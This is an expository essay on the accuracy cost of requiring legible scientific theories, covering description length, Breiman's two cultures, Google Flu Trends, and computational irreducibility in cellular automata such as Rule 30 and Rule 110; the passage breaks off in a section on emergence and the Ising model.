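# Scientific fields without short laws and the accuracy cost of legible theories

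## What a short law is and how the accuracy cost of legibility is measured

A short law predicts many observations and is brief enough for a person to write down and reason with. Newton's law of gravitation is the usual example. Two bodies attract each other with a force $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a single measured constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this equation predicts how a stone falls and how the Moon moves. A student can also see from it, without calculating any forces, that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

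Some of the most accurate predictions in science now come from neural networks, which are very different from short laws. A neural network is a large function whose numerical parameters a computer tunes until the outputs match a store of examples. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that forecasts global weather. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, which its developers tuned on 39 years of weather records. Nobody can reduce those parameters to a short formula that a forecaster could reason with. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago (227 quantities at each of about a million grid points) to predict the state six hours ahead. Repeatedly feeding the output back in gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute. On 90.3% of 1,380 test targets, its error was lower than that of the leading conventional forecast, which the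 European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by solving physical equations on a supercomputer. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a global model built on GraphCast in December 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*, and describes the model as operational.

If whole fields have no short law, a scientist who insists on theories that people can read gives up some predictive power. How much depends on the field and on what people mean by "no short law".

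### Three meanings of "no compact law exists"

One meaning is that scientists know the basic equations but cannot solve them. In a 1929 paper on the quantum mechanics of atoms with many electrons, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were "completely known", but that applying them exactly gave equations "much too complicated to be soluble". He concluded that physicists should develop approximate methods that explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation. His claim is therefore about how much work it takes to get answers from the laws, and it leaves open whether a short approximate rule would be enough.

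A stronger claim is that the map from question to answer has no short formula, exact or approximate. Pure chance is the clearest case. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The other records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the string. Most scientific data lie between these two cases.

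Showing that no short formula exists is much harder than failing to find one. It is a theorem that no computer program can find the shortest description of every data set, however fast the machine. Grünwald adds that data that look like noise under today's models may compress very well under a model nobody has tried. In practice, then, a claim that there is no short formula nearly always means that people searched and did not find one, so the strength of the claim depends on how good the search was.

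The strongest claim is that no method can predict the outcome of a process faster than running it step by step, a property called computational irreducibility. This would rule out shortcuts by neural networks as well as by equations. The claim is easy to overstate, because whether it holds depends on what is being predicted. The European Centre's simulation takes about an hour to produce a ten-day weather forecast and GraphCast takes under a minute, so there is a shortcut to an approximate forecast, though there may be none to the exact position of every gust.

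None of these claims implies the next. Nobody can solve the equations of motion for all the molecules in a jar of gas, yet its pressure, volume and temperature obey a one-line law. A network too long to read can still run quickly. The argument that legible theories are less accurate depends on the claim about formulas. Unsolvable equations can still have short approximations, and if a system were totally irreducible, networks would have no advantage over short formulas. The later sections on proteins, atomic forces, drugs and turbulence cover which claim applies in each field.

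### Legibility and its cost

Legibility is the degree to which a trained person can read a model, follow why it predicts what it does and foresee its behaviour in new cases. At the far end from Newton's law stands the black-box predictor, a model (usually a large neural network) whose inner workings people cannot follow even when its outputs are accurate. The accuracy cost of legibility is then a difference between two errors, for one task and one body of data:

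$$\text{cost} = E(\text{best legible model}) - E(\text{best model of any kind}).$$

If the best readable formula for tomorrow's temperature were off by 1.2 degrees on average and the best network by 1.0, the accuracy cost would be 0.2 degrees. The cost can be zero but not negative, because a legible model that beat every network would itself be the best model of any kind.

The accuracy lost by making theories legible matters for AI safety because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. If such a system had to state its theories in a form people can read, this loss would be its disadvantage against competing black-box systems.

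Comparing models on the same task and data is harder than it seems. GraphCast's lead over the European forecast, for instance, does not measure the accuracy cost of legibility, because the conventional system is a huge simulation rather than a compact law, and it cannot learn directly from the historical archive that GraphCast trained on. Even to compare the two systems' skill fairly, Lam and colleagues had to score each against its own version of the true weather and choose starting times at which neither had the advantage of using later observations. The error measure matters too, because a forecaster can lower squared error by blurring an uncertain prediction. GraphCast's forecasts do blur at long range, so the team also applied the best possible blurring to both systems, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of targets.

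The measured accuracy cost can also depend on the choice of test cases. *VERaiPHY*, a guide to machine learning in physics (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), notes that a closed formula often extrapolates successfully, meaning that it predicts well for conditions outside the range of the data. An accuracy cost measured inside that range may therefore shrink or disappear outside it.

Researchers increasingly use symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the best legible model. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in an equation whose form, such as a straight line, is fixed in advance, while symbolic regression also varies the form. The most common programs start with a random population of formulas, discard the ones that fit badly, and make new ones by changing part of a formula or swapping parts between two.

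These searches can miss the correct formula even when the data contain no noise. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reports a test of six programs on 100,000 noiseless points from the ordinary bell curve. Only Desmond's own program, which tries every formula up to a set length, found the curve in its simplest form. One other found it with superfluous parameters, and the remaining four returned approximations. But the work of exhaustive search grows exponentially with formula length, and the program stops at about ten symbols. A measured accuracy cost therefore depends on the researchers' efforts as well as on the field, since a better search for formulas would lower it and a better network would raise it.

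A single number for the accuracy cost also doesn't show where the accuracy comes from. To see that, researchers plot every candidate model by its complexity and its error and look at the Pareto front. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024), which draws such a front for models of cloud cover among other things, defines a model as being on the front if no other model does at least as well on every measure and strictly better on one. The paper also separates the true front, which is generally out of reach, from the empirical front, which is based on the models people have actually built. To measure the accuracy cost, one marks the complexity beyond which people can no longer follow a model, then compares the lowest error among the readable models with the lowest error overall. If the front is nearly flat beyond that mark, choosing a readable model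 sacrifices little accuracy.

### Description length

A Pareto front does not settle which of its models to use. As Desmond complains, every model on it counts as "the best", and nothing in the plot fixes how much accuracy should pay for one more symbol. Description length supplies an exchange rate by measuring both in bits. It is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data:

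$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model}).$$

Grünwald illustrates the minimum description length principle with a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Sending the table digit by digit takes more bits than sending the coefficients of Newton's formula, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. A better formula leaves smaller deviations, which take fewer bits, but an overly elaborate one uses more bits on its coefficients than it saves. The best model gives the shortest total message.

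If the errors follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error), the number of bits needed to correct $n$ observations includes the term $\frac{n}{2}\log_2 \sigma^2$. Only this term changes from one fitted model to another. Halving the variance therefore saves $n/2$ bits, or 500 bits for 1,000 observations.

Each parameter takes about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to record, or about 5 bits when $n$ is 1,000. This is because the data determine a parameter only to within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which leaves about $\sqrt{n}$ distinguishable values, and recording it more finely would waste bits. At that sample size, a model that halves the error variance can have about 100 extra parameters before the total number of bits increases.

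With a million observations the same halving saves 500,000 bits, while the price of a parameter has only crept up to 10 bits. About 50,000 extra parameters now pay for themselves. Small gains start to pay too: a 1% cut in the variance is worth one parameter at a thousand observations and more than 700 at a million. At a billion observations, a halving would justify some 33 million parameters, which is roughly the size of GraphCast. (That last comparison is loose. The formula assumes independent observations that far outnumber the parameters, and neighbouring weather readings are anything but independent. Even 100 parameters on 1,000 observations strains it.)

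More data therefore justifies less compact models where the extra parameters reduce the error. If a short law already captures everything except noise, a more complex model cannot substantially reduce the error, so the short law remains the better choice however much data arrives. Grünwald gives an intermediate case, in which the true curve is the exponential $e^x$ but the only candidates are polynomials, which are sums of powers of $x$. As data accumulate, the description-length rule selects polynomials of higher and higher degree without limit. Once the candidates include the exponential function, one short formula is enough. The complexity grew because the list lacked the exponential, but someone who saw only the polynomials could easily have concluded that the curve itself was complex.

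Scarce data, by contrast, favor shorter formulas, sometimes even shorter than the accepted law. Desmond scored formulas against 32 measurements of how fast the universe expanded at different times. A five-symbol formula beat the seven-symbol Friedmann equation of standard cosmology by a probability ratio of 1,240 to 1, and 37 other formulas also beat the Friedmann equation. Desmond does not take this as a refutation. The winning formula and the Friedmann equation behave almost alike over the limited range of the data, so the winner scores better because it is shorter. The shortest description of a small data set is a reasonable choice, but it may well not be the law.

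### Why parameter count is a poor measure of legibility

Many comparisons measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters, mainly because the count is easy to get, but it is a flawed measure in several ways. Beucler and colleagues also use it, while noting that they know of no universally accepted measure of complexity for such models in the geosciences.

Two formulas with the same number of parameters can differ in the range of data they can fit. Grünwald cites two laws from psychology that relate the strength of a stimulus, such as light, to how strong it feels. Stevens's law is a power law, $y = ax^b$, and Fechner's is logarithmic, $y = a\ln(x+b)$, and each has two free parameters. When researchers generated many noisy samples of four points from Fechner's law, Stevens's law fitted 67% of them better than Fechner's did.

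A large network's parameter count is a poor guide to its accuracy and no guide to its readability. Pangu-Weather, another weather network, has about 256 million parameters, seven times as many as GraphCast, and a meteorologist can't read either network. GraphCast was more accurate on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported.

Counting five bits per parameter also fails for networks with more parameters than training examples. By that count they should predict new cases badly, but they often predict them well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that stating a network's parameters in bits requires rounding them, and that the choice of rounding affects the answer. They use a code that never sends the parameters. Sender and receiver both train the same network on the first batch of examples, use it to encode the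 next batch, retrain on everything so far, and continue. Their measure of complexity is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding the data under the finished network. On two standard image datasets, its correlations with the gap between training error and error on new cases were above 0.9. It is a better measure of how much a network has learned from its data, but a network that scores well on it is no easier to read.

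Even among formulas, a shorter one can be harder to understand. When Desmond searched for the energy function that might have driven the universe's earliest expansion, $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\phi))))$ ranked first by description length. It has few symbols and no free parameters, but Desmond thinks it unlikely to come from any sensible physical theory. Desmond then changed the scoring to favour combinations of operations found in published theories of this early expansion. The formula that then ranked first, $\theta_0(\theta_1 + \log(\phi)^2)$, has two free parameters but is far easier for a physicist to understand. Legibility depends partly on what the reader has already learned, so the direct test is whether a trained person, given the model and a new case, can tell roughly what the model will predict.

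## The case for putting prediction before explanation

Some statisticians and computer scientists think science should not give up any accuracy to make theories legible. They argue that a theory becomes trustworthy by predicting cases that were not used to build it. If an unreadable model predicts those cases better than a readable one, it matches nature more closely, and anything the readable model seems to show about causes comes from a less accurate description. They conclude that scientists should choose the most accurate model first and then work out what it has learned.

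### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known version of this argument is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman, who had consulted for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume that the data came from a formula of a known shape plus random noise, and they estimate the numbers in that formula. Algorithmic modellers treat the process that produced the data as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

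Breiman complained that data modellers draw conclusions about their own formula and report them as conclusions about nature. The usual checks do little to stop this. In a simulated problem with seven variables, he found that standard tests of fit did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

Even a careful data modeller runs into what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each equation is perfectly readable, but each gives a different account of which variables matter. Neural networks have the same trouble. Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different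 random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later argued that, where so many models do equally well, a simple one is probably among them; a later section covers that reply.)

Breiman also held that simplicity and accuracy conflict, citing a comparison of single decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and anyone can follow it. A random forest consists of many trees, each grown with some randomness, which vote on the answer, and a hundred trees are too many for anyone to follow at once. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten of Breiman's data sets, but the gain varied a great deal. On handwritten digits the error fell from 17.1% to 6.2%, while on diabetes cases it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. A single tree is just one kind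 of readable model, and a more accurate kind might have closed part of these gaps.

One of Breiman's examples uses 19 measurements from each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which doctors know how to read, turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability. Its error rate was 17.4%, while a random forest's was 12.3%.

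The two models also gave different results about which measurements mattered. The regression's coefficients, read in the usual way, marked measurements 7 and 11 as important. But a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. To find which measurements mattered in the forest, Breiman shuffled one at a time among patients the trees had not trained on and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for measurements 12 and 17, which were so highly correlated that either one alone predicted as well as both. Doctors who trusted the regression would have watched the wrong measurements. Breiman concluded that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information".

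The same example also gives some support to the case for readable models, although Breiman did not make this point. A logistic regression on measurement 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than the regression on all 19. A forest on measurement 12 alone had an error of 14.3%, and it is easy to read because a model with one input can be plotted as a curve. The full forest's advantage was about 5 percentage points over the regression on all 19 measurements, but only about 2 over the one-input forest, or roughly three patients out of 155. The real gap may be somewhat larger, because Breiman picked measurement 12 after seeing these same patients. He needed a black box to find the right measurement, but a readable model could then achieve most of the accuracy.

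### The replies by Cox and Efron

Of the statisticians whose comments the journal printed with Breiman's article, David Cox disagreed most. He accepted that a purely empirical black box is sometimes the better choice, and gave short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely cases, where the conditions being predicted resemble those in the data. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for quite different conditions. He gave the example of predicting how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. No record of past patients contains that change, so the forecaster needs some understanding of the process that causes the cancers. Cox also suspected that poor data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than a poor choice of model does.

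Bradley Efron was friendlier but warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to choose favorable examples or put less effort into tuning the dull old standard. The hepatitis regression may be a mild case of this, since a single measurement predicted better than all 19 together. Efron also thought that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys aim to identify causes.

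In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox about the X-rays. He accepted that when data are too scarce to support a prediction and someone must still make a decision, it is reasonable to use a model built from scientific common sense. The remaining dispute is over how often scientists have adequate data for the question they care about. Breiman thought the answer was changing quickly, with astronomers already holding records of two billion objects.

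Breiman argued against Efron that science moves from simple theories to complex ones. He pointed out that general relativity is harder than Newton's gravity, and that nobody studies nuclear reactions by treating atoms as hard balls. The relativity example is weaker than it looks, because Einstein's field equations fit on one line and a trained physicist can reason with them, so they are still a compact law. The quantum equations for a system of molecules, which Breiman also cited, support his argument better, since physicists accept them although they are extremely hard to interpret.

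In *The Two Cultures*, written twenty years after Breiman's article, the statistician Robert Kass rejected Breiman's analysis, though he thought the observations were important and timely. Kass thought that prediction is one component of science and that Breiman used it to mischaracterize the whole. He also objected that Breiman expected statistical models to represent well-established mechanisms, a standard he thought they cannot meet.

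### More data and the "end of theory"

Breiman's argument allowed for fields where a simple data model works best. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google, gave a reason to expect that some fields will never have such a model. It contrasted physics, which has neat formulas, with the study of human language, where even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. It advised researchers in fields without such formulas to stop looking for elegant theories and use very large amounts of data instead.

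Halevy, Norvig and Pereira drew their main evidence from speech recognition and machine translation, where programs that counted word sequences in huge collections of text had beaten programs built on elaborate grammatical rules. They called these models simple, which is true of their form, since each predicts the next word from how often it has followed the previous few. But the table of counts is enormous (Google had released one drawn from a trillion words of web text), so a full description of the model is too long for anyone to read, although any single entry is easy to understand.

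Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, had gone much further a year earlier in *The End of Theory* (2008). Anderson claimed that very large data sets make the scientific method obsolete, because scientists with enough data no longer need hypotheses, models or mechanisms and "correlation is enough". His examples included Google's advertising business, which matched advertisements to web pages without any theory of what either was about. Anderson also quoted Norvig as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied that he had never said this and did not agree with it, and the language programs he defended are themselves very large models.

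Google itself soon provided a test with Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, which used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figures, based on visits to doctors, with a delay of a week or two. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 whose combined frequency tracked them best. The resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures for a later season, which the engineers had held back for testing.

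Google Flu Trends later missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, found that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A forecast that used only the CDC's figures from earlier weeks had an average error about a third lower, 0.311 compared with 0.486 for Google's.

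Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons for Google Flu Trends' errors. With 50 million candidate search terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to match the flu data by chance or because they shared its season. The engineers had removed searches about high school basketball by hand, which required some knowledge of flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which changed what people typed without changing how many were ill.

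Flu Trends is strong evidence against Anderson, but much weaker evidence against black boxes. Its final formula was short, with the combined frequency of the chosen searches as its only input, and the forecast that beat it also contained no theory of how flu spreads. Flu Trends failed because it relied on a correlation found in one period holding in the next. The searches still carried some information. When Lazer and colleagues combined Flu Trends with the CDC's earlier figures, the average error fell to 0.232, lower than for either alone.

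### When a false model predicts better than the true one

Accurate prediction and reliable information about causes do not always go together, even in the simplest statistical models, although Breiman expected them to. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) warned researchers not to assume that a model with high explanatory power also predicts well, and showed that a model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than the true model.

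Two-variable regression is enough to see why. Suppose that the truth is

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and all variables are measured from their averages. One researcher fits the true form to $n$ observations. Another leaves out $x_2$ and fits $y$ to $x_1$ alone. Both then predict a new case.

The noise in the new case harms both predictions equally, so only the rest of the error matters. Let $\gamma x_1$ be the best guess at $x_2$ from $x_1$ in the data, and let $d = x_2 - \gamma x_1$ be the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ does not reveal. Leaving out $x_2$ makes the prediction wrong by $\beta_2 d$ on average, which adds $\beta_2^2 d^2$ to the expected squared error. Keeping $x_2$ avoids this, but the researcher must now estimate $\beta_2$ from noisy data. The uncertainty in the estimate $\hat\beta_2$ adds $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_2)\,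 d^2$. The factor $d^2$ appears on both sides, so the false model predicts better whenever

$$\beta_2^2 < \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\, s_2^2\, (1-\rho^2)},$$

where $s_2^2$ is the variance of $x_2$ and $\rho$ is its correlation with $x_1$. In words, dropping a variable helps if its true effect is smaller than the typical error in estimating that effect. The conditions that Shmueli lists can be read off the formula: noisy data, a small effect, few observations, and a strong correlation between the variables.

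With $\sigma = 1$, $s_2 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the false model predicts better with up to 69 observations, and the true one with 70 or more. If the two variables are uncorrelated, the changeover comes at 25 observations.

This result helps the case for putting prediction first, because it shows that a scientist who insists on the true model can lose accuracy. It also helps the case for legible models, because here the shorter formula predicts better. Someone who cares only about prediction has no general reason to prefer big models. As with description length, which size of model is better depends on how much data there is.

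The smaller model provides less information about causes. It omits the effect of $x_2$ and includes part of it in the estimated effect of $x_1$. In the example, if both variables have the same variance, the estimated effect of $x_1$ is too large by 0.16 on average. With fewer than 70 observations, the smaller model is still a reasonable choice, because its estimate of $\beta_1$ is closer to the truth on average than the larger model's very noisy one. But if a hundred teams each fit the larger model to 50 observations and average their results, most of the noise cancels, while the error of 0.16 would remain if they all used the smaller model, regardless of the number of teams.

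### Interventions and new questions

More data does not always fix this sort of error. A falling barometer predicts a storm, and a million more readings would improve the forecast, but nobody can prevent a storm by holding up the needle. The same problem is less obvious in the hepatitis data. Measurements 12 and 17 predict death about equally well, and a doctor cannot tell from the forest's accuracy which of them, if either, is worth treating. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog on causal inference from the University of California, Los Angeles, credits Cox and Efron with noticing this gap in Breiman's article when it appeared.

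A defender of prediction can answer that the effect of a treatment is also something to predict. Cox conceded that the purpose of a clinical trial could be described as predicting what a treatment will do to future patients. In a trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so its link with recovery cannot come from some other difference between the patients. A black box trained on enough trials could forecast the results of treatments even if no one could read it. On this view, predicting the effects of interventions requires data from interventions but does not require a legible model.

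This answer seems right where such data exist. Often they do not, as with Cox's X-rays, and then people have to use knowledge from elsewhere, such as how radiation damages cells. They can check each assumption of a readable model against that knowledge, but they can check little of a black box except its outputs.

New questions raise a similar difficulty. A network trained to predict whether patients survive cannot predict how long they take to recover until someone collects new examples and trains it again. Engineers could use Newton's law of gravitation to plan satellite orbits without refitting it. Still, black boxes can suggest questions. Breiman ran a random forest on data from 345 patients with liver complaints and used it to measure how alike they were. The severely ill patients fell into two groups, one with high scores on three of the blood tests and one with low scores. According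 to Breiman, a standard regression would not have revealed this structure. Doctors would have to determine whether the groups have different diseases, but they would hardly have thought to investigate this without the forest's results.

### Prediction without understanding

Some critics would reject the best predictor even if it handled interventions well, because they think the aim of science is to understand. The linguist Noam Chomsky is the most prominent of them. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011, he criticized researchers who call a statistical model successful when it merely imitates unanalysed data. In an interview the next year, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless video of the view from a window. Chomsky granted that the computer would predict what happens outside the window better than physicists ever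 could, but he said this would not be physics.

Norvig answered in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), whose title borrows from Breiman. He agreed that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but thought people could learn a good deal by studying where it succeeds and fails. His best example was a test of one of Chomsky's claims. In 1957 Chomsky had written that no statistical model could distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, from the same words in reverse order, because neither had ever occurred in English. In 2000 Pereira trained a statistical model on newspaper text, and it rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable. This result refuted Chomsky's claim, although the model did not explain grammar.

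The dispute has returned with the use of networks in the natural sciences. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". He would find this unacceptable because, in his view, the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Grace Huckins reports his view in *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, a book excerpt that MIT Technology Review published in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Huckins adds that even fundamental laws extracted from a network might not advance understanding if people could not make sense of the network's methods. Krenn thinks that other tools, perhaps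 AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Philosophers tend to separate whether people are justified in believing a black box's outputs from whether those outputs help them understand the subject. Krenn's worry combines the two. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart (2026) finds it fair to say that the record of AlphaFold, the network that predicts protein structures, justifies belief in its next prediction, but treats AI's contribution to understanding as a separate question. A track record can justify belief without adding to understanding, just as a patient can reasonably trust a good doctor without learning any medicine.

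The physicist Sara Imari Walker doubts that a model's past success extends to new cases as far as people hope. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, Walker (2025) notes that AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth, but needs further input for proteins built from the hundreds found in meteorites. Those data do not exist, so a larger network would not help. She also argues that automation looks inevitable only if science is only a method of observing, hypothesizing and testing. She cites the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who denied that any universal method exists, and suggests that methods usually come after discoveries. That may well be true historically, but it leaves open whether discovery needs a human who understands the result.

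There is a little evidence on whether people can learn ideas from a neural network. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters study ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving positions chosen to illustrate them, with no explanation in words. According to Newsroom America, the players got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, though how completely is hard to judge. Chess is a favorable case, because a player can test a new idea on the next position and does not have to justify it to anyone. Science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a colleague who used a method successfully but could not explain it to them.

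## The case that some systems allow no shortcut

Both sides in these disputes assumed that some model, readable or not, could predict the system. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, thinks many systems have no such model because they are computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing can predict them faster than running them step by step. If he is right, the short law people ask for often does not exist.

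### Rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs anyone can write. The kind he studied most is a row of cells, each black or white. To produce the next row, the program looks at each cell together with its left and right neighbours and picks a colour for the cell below. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule has to give one answer for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30 is:

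| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary, which gives the rule its name. A single black cell in an endless white row grows like this:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of the last row is 1, for example, because the three cells above it are 0, 1 and 1.

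The middle column of Rule 30's pattern starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are black (1). That is about 25,000 more than half, which is unremarkable because a billion fair coin tosses would typically differ from half by about 16,000.

Finding the $n$th cell of this column by running the rule takes about $n^2$ cell updates. Wolfram offered one prize for settling whether any method can do it in fewer than about $n$ steps, another for whether the column ever starts to repeat, and a third for whether the two colours are equally common in the long run. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a guide by the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

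Mathematicians have ruled out a few simple possibilities for Rule 30's middle column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles permanently on one colour. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) sets a minimum size for one kind of shortcut, a machine that reads the binary digits of $n$, lowest first, and gives the column's $n$th cell. Such a machine would need at least 8,191 states, if one exists at all. Two states are enough for some other sequences that never repeat.

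Other automata do have shortcuts. Under Rule 22, a new cell is black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the pattern that grows from one black cell. It follows that the number of black cells in row $m$ is

$$2^{b} \times 3^{\,m \bmod 2},$$

where $b$ is the number of 1s in the binary form of $m/2$, rounded down. For row one million, $m/2$ is 500,000, which has seven 1s in binary, so the row has $2^7 = 128$ black cells. Nobody has to compute the 999,999 rows before it.

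### What mathematicians have proved

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that another of the 256 rules, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Because Rule 110 can imitate any program, its long-run behaviour is also undecidable, which means that no method can answer every question about it.

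Cook's proof needs a starting row with patterns that repeat forever on both sides, and nobody knows whether Rule 110 can still carry out every possible computation from a finite pattern, according to Esolang's *Rule 110*.

Undecidability concerns what a system does over unlimited time, but scientists usually want to know what happens after a definite number of steps. Running the rule always gives the answer, so the question is whether a faster method exists. Cook's construction imitated other computers very slowly, but Neary and Woods greatly reduced the slowdown in 2006, according to Elementary CA Zoo's *Rule 110 · Class IV · universality*. With their version, a method that drastically shortened every run of Rule 110 would also drastically shorten every computation, which computer scientists proved impossible in the 1960s. Rule 110 is therefore irreducible in the worst case. Many of its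 runs may still be easy to predict, because a machine that can do any computation can also do trivial ones.

Wolfram's own claim is much broader and remains a conjecture. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he took the result on Rule 110 as a sign that very simple rules are enough for universal computation. He expects most systems whose behaviour looks complex, in nature as well as in programs, to be irreducible. His evidence comes mainly from watching a great many programs run, and nobody has proved that even Rule 30 is irreducible.

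### The counting argument

There is another reason to expect short laws to be rare, and it has nothing to do with how long a process takes to run. Suppose a yes-or-no answer depends on ten yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, and a function has to give an answer for each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ different functions. A formula is a string of bits once someone types it into a computer, and there are fewer than $2^{101}$ strings of at most 100 bits. The share of functions with a formula that short is therefore below

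$$\frac{2^{101}}{2^{1024}} = 2^{-923},$$

which is less than one in $10^{277}$. Even 1,000 bits, nearly the length of the full table of answers, are enough for at most one function in eight million.

The same arithmetic limits neural networks. GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters take about 1.2 billion bits to store at 32 bits each, while a table with a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 31 yes-or-no facts takes 2.1 billion. A network of that size can therefore represent almost none of the possible functions of 31 such facts. Yet GraphCast forecasts well from more than 200 million numbers, so the weather must be very unlike a function picked at random.

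The counting argument cannot show that any particular field lacks a short law, because the functions found in nature do not seem to be a random sample of all possible functions. It does show that networks can represent far more functions than short formulas can, since almost none of the functions that a billion bits can specify has a 100-bit formula.

A shortcut can also be fast without being short. Suppose someone fills in all 1,024 answers by tossing a coin. A computer can look up any answer instantly, but almost certainly no 100-bit formula gives the same table. Rule 30, by contrast, has a law that fits on one line, and anyone can follow each step, but nobody can foresee the result without doing all the steps.

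### Large-scale properties that no method can compute in general

In physics, the argument that microscopic laws are not enough goes back to Philip Anderson's article "More Is Different" (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that people could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Many of his examples involve symmetry. The laws of quantum mechanics treat a molecule's two mirror-image forms alike, and a small molecule such as ammonia flips between its two forms billions of times a second. But a sugar molecule from a living thing keeps the same handedness, which someone who knew only the symmetrical laws would hardly have predicted. Anderson thought that each level of organisation has its own laws and needs its own concepts.

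In *More Really is Different* (2008), Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues considered Anderson's examples largely speculative and looked for a proof. They used the Ising model, in which a magnet is a grid of spins. Each spin is 0 or 1 and interacts only with its neighbours, and at the lowest temperature the grid takes the arrangement with the least energy. Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins that perform logic operations in this state, so fixing the spins on one edge of a block determines those on the opposite edge. When they tiled a plane with these blocks, the lowest-energy arrangement encoded the history of a cellular automaton, with one row of blocks for each step.

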